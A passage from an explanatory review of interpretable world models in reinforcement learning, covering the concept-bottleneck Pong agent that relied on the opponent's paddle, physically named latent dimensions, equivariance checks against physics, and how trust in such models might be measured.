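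This is a reason for caution about world models such as DisWM, which are presented as interpretable on the basis of traversals. Even if the traversals are accurate, a person who sees them might still not understand the latent code.

Interactive reconstruction provides limited evidence about world models because it uses still pictures, with no actions or forecasts. Someone could learn what each slider does and still not know whether a transition model will move the square correctly. The sliders also controlled only the raw latent dimensions. Researchers could search a mixed code for directions that change one property at a time and attach the sliders to those. If people did equally well with these sliders, there would be less reason to separate the factors during training.

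Some later papers measure interpretability automatically. *Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling* (2026) checks whether each part of a code predicts its intended skill measure, and whether swapping that part changes mainly the intended features of the behaviour. *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* (2025) uses feature attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output. These scores are easier to obtain than answers from participants, but they describe a model's structure and don't measure whether a person can understand it.

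### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

Delfosse and colleagues built agents that have to choose their actions from quantities people can name. This design is called a concept bottleneck. Their agents work in stages:

1. A program reads the objects' properties, such as position, size and colour, from the game's memory.
2. Fixed formulas calculate relations between objects, such as the distance between them.
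3. A small network learns to choose actions from these quantities.
4. An algorithm converts the trained network into a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests.

A person can then follow the tests that led to any action. The researchers found that at one moment in Pong, the agent had compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, and the correlation between the paddle's height and the ball's is above 0.99. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable guide.

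To confirm the fault, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The agent's score fell to about the level of random play. Ordinary deep networks trained on Pong failed in the same way, although nothing had seemed wrong with them. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influence a network's choice, had marked the ball and both paddles.

The researchers fixed the problem by simply removing the opponent from the list of objects. Agents trained on the shortened list could play both the normal game and the version with the invisible opponent. Hiding the opponent during training might also have worked for an ordinary network, but someone would have had to suspect the problem first.

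A probe could easily have missed it. Because the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation of 0.99, a probe could predict the ball's height with an R² of about 0.98 from the paddle's height alone. A high score would therefore be weak evidence that the network tracks the ball.

The methods for discovering factors might not have helped either. The ball and the opponent's paddle are far from statistically independent, so beta-VAE could save capacity by storing their heights in one dimension. Methods based on control give little reason to separate factors the agent doesn't control, and the agent can't move the opponent's paddle directly. The audit worked because the researchers supplied the ball and the opponent as separate objects from the start.

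A robot cannot read object positions from a game's memory, so Delfosse and colleagues tested versions of their agents with imperfect inputs, in which 5% of objects went undetected and positions had random errors of about three pixels. These versions kept the neural network instead of converting it into a tree. They learned about as well as with perfect inputs in every game but one.

This is the best example here of a readable state exposing a fault that mattered. But the fault was in a policy, and there was no transition model to inspect. The researchers also did the inspecting themselves, so the study does not measure how often other people would find such a fault.

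### Latent dimensions with physical names

Mao and Ruchkin link the numbers in a world model's latent state to named quantities. They use weak supervision, which means training on rough labels, in this case intervals that should contain the true value. For example, a car's exact speed may be unknown, but it is unlikely to exceed 350 kilometres per hour. Training pushes the relevant latent number towards values drawn from the interval.

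Errors in the intervals tend to average out if the intervals are too high for some pictures and too low for others, but if they were all too high, the model would learn the same bias. The researchers generated the intervals from the simulator's true states and added errors, so the experiments did not test labels from a real source of rough labels.

The transition model also contains prior knowledge. Mao and Ruchkin give it the equations of motion and let it learn only unknown constants, such as masses and lengths. An expanded version of the paper compares this design with others on CartPole. These are the errors in the predicted physical state when the labels had errors of up to 10% of each quantity's range:

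| Encoder | Transition model | Error after 10 steps | Error after 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-VAE with labels | Learned recurrent network | 8.33 | 8.35 |
| Discrete codes with labels | Learned transformer | 3.83 | 5.86 |
| Beta-VAE with labels | Equations | 1.32 | 3.09 |
| Mao and Ruchkin's | Equations | 0.96 | 2.15 |

Their model has the lowest error, but much of the benefit comes from the equations. Replacing the beta-VAE version's recurrent network with equations reduced the error after 10 steps by 84%. Changing the encoder as well reduced the remaining error by 27%. So the experiment shows that people can improve a model by building in what they know about physics. It gives much less evidence that naming the latent dimensions improves forecasts by itself.

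A learned constant can have a readable name such as "mass" and still have the wrong value. With no errors added to the labels, the model learned a cart mass of 1.27 when the true value was 1.00, a pole mass of 0.127 instead of 0.10, and a pushing force of 12.7 instead of 10. All three are 27% too high. Mao and Ruchkin point out that multiplying the masses and the force by the same number leaves every acceleration unchanged. Because of this identifiability problem, the model can predict the motion perfectly with the wrong values, and no recording of the motion would reveal the mistake.

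### Checking a forecast against physics

Peper and colleagues define a physically interpretable world model by two requirements. There must be a map v from the latent state z to the physical state, and

v(dyn(z)) = dyn_phys(v(z)),

where dyn is the model's transition function and dyn_phys is the true one. This is the equivariance condition again, but with v translating latent states into physical ones, so a model with a readable state but wrong forecasts fails it. However, the definition does not limit how complicated v may be, so a thoroughly mixed code could pass. In their experiments, Peper and colleagues avoid this by training the first few of 64 latent dimensions to match named quantities.

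They argue that such a model would be easier to debug, because people could compare its predictions with known physics. Suppose a cart's state is a position of 1.00 metres and a speed of 0.5 metres per second. After 0.02 seconds, the cart should be at 1.01 metres. If the model predicts 1.05, a person can see that something is wrong without knowing where the cart really is.

This check is useful for a transition model that has learned its own rules. It can't catch much in Mao and Ruchkin's model because that model obeys the equations by design. If the encoder estimates the starting position incorrectly, the whole forecast will be wrong even though it is consistent with physics. Mao and Ruchkin acknowledge that such encoding errors build up over long forecasts.

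Peper and colleagues also hope that readable states will make formal verification possible, which means proving that a system stays within specified limits. To make this more practical, they split the decoder into three smaller networks that each draw part of the picture. For CartPole, this reduced the number of parameters by 28% but raised the reconstruction error from 0.029 to 0.052. The experiment measured only size and reconstruction quality, so it doesn't show how much easier the proofs would become.

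### Trust that nobody has measured

A machine can compare forecasts with later observations, which can catch errors that a physics check would miss. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a safety filter that measures the distance between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder infers from the new observation. As the distance grows, the filter becomes more cautious. This adjusts how far the system relies on its world model without needing a latent state that people can read.

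No published study appears to have measured whether people trust a disentangled world model more than an entangled one, or whether their trust is better founded. To measure both, a study would need to count the right and wrong forecasts people accept separately. Suppose 80 of 100 forecasts are right. With a plain display, people accept 70 of the right forecasts and 10 of the wrong ones. With a labelled state, they accept 78 and 19. The labels have increased trust, but the share of accepted forecasts that are wrong has risen from 12.5% to almost 20%.

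A fair study would also need a third group, who see the same quantities read by probes from a mixed state. Otherwise, any benefit might come simply from showing people named quantities, regardless of how the model stores them. Ross and colleagues caution, based on earlier research on interpretability tools, that people engage with a display when researchers ask them to think aloud but can easily ignore it in ordinary use.
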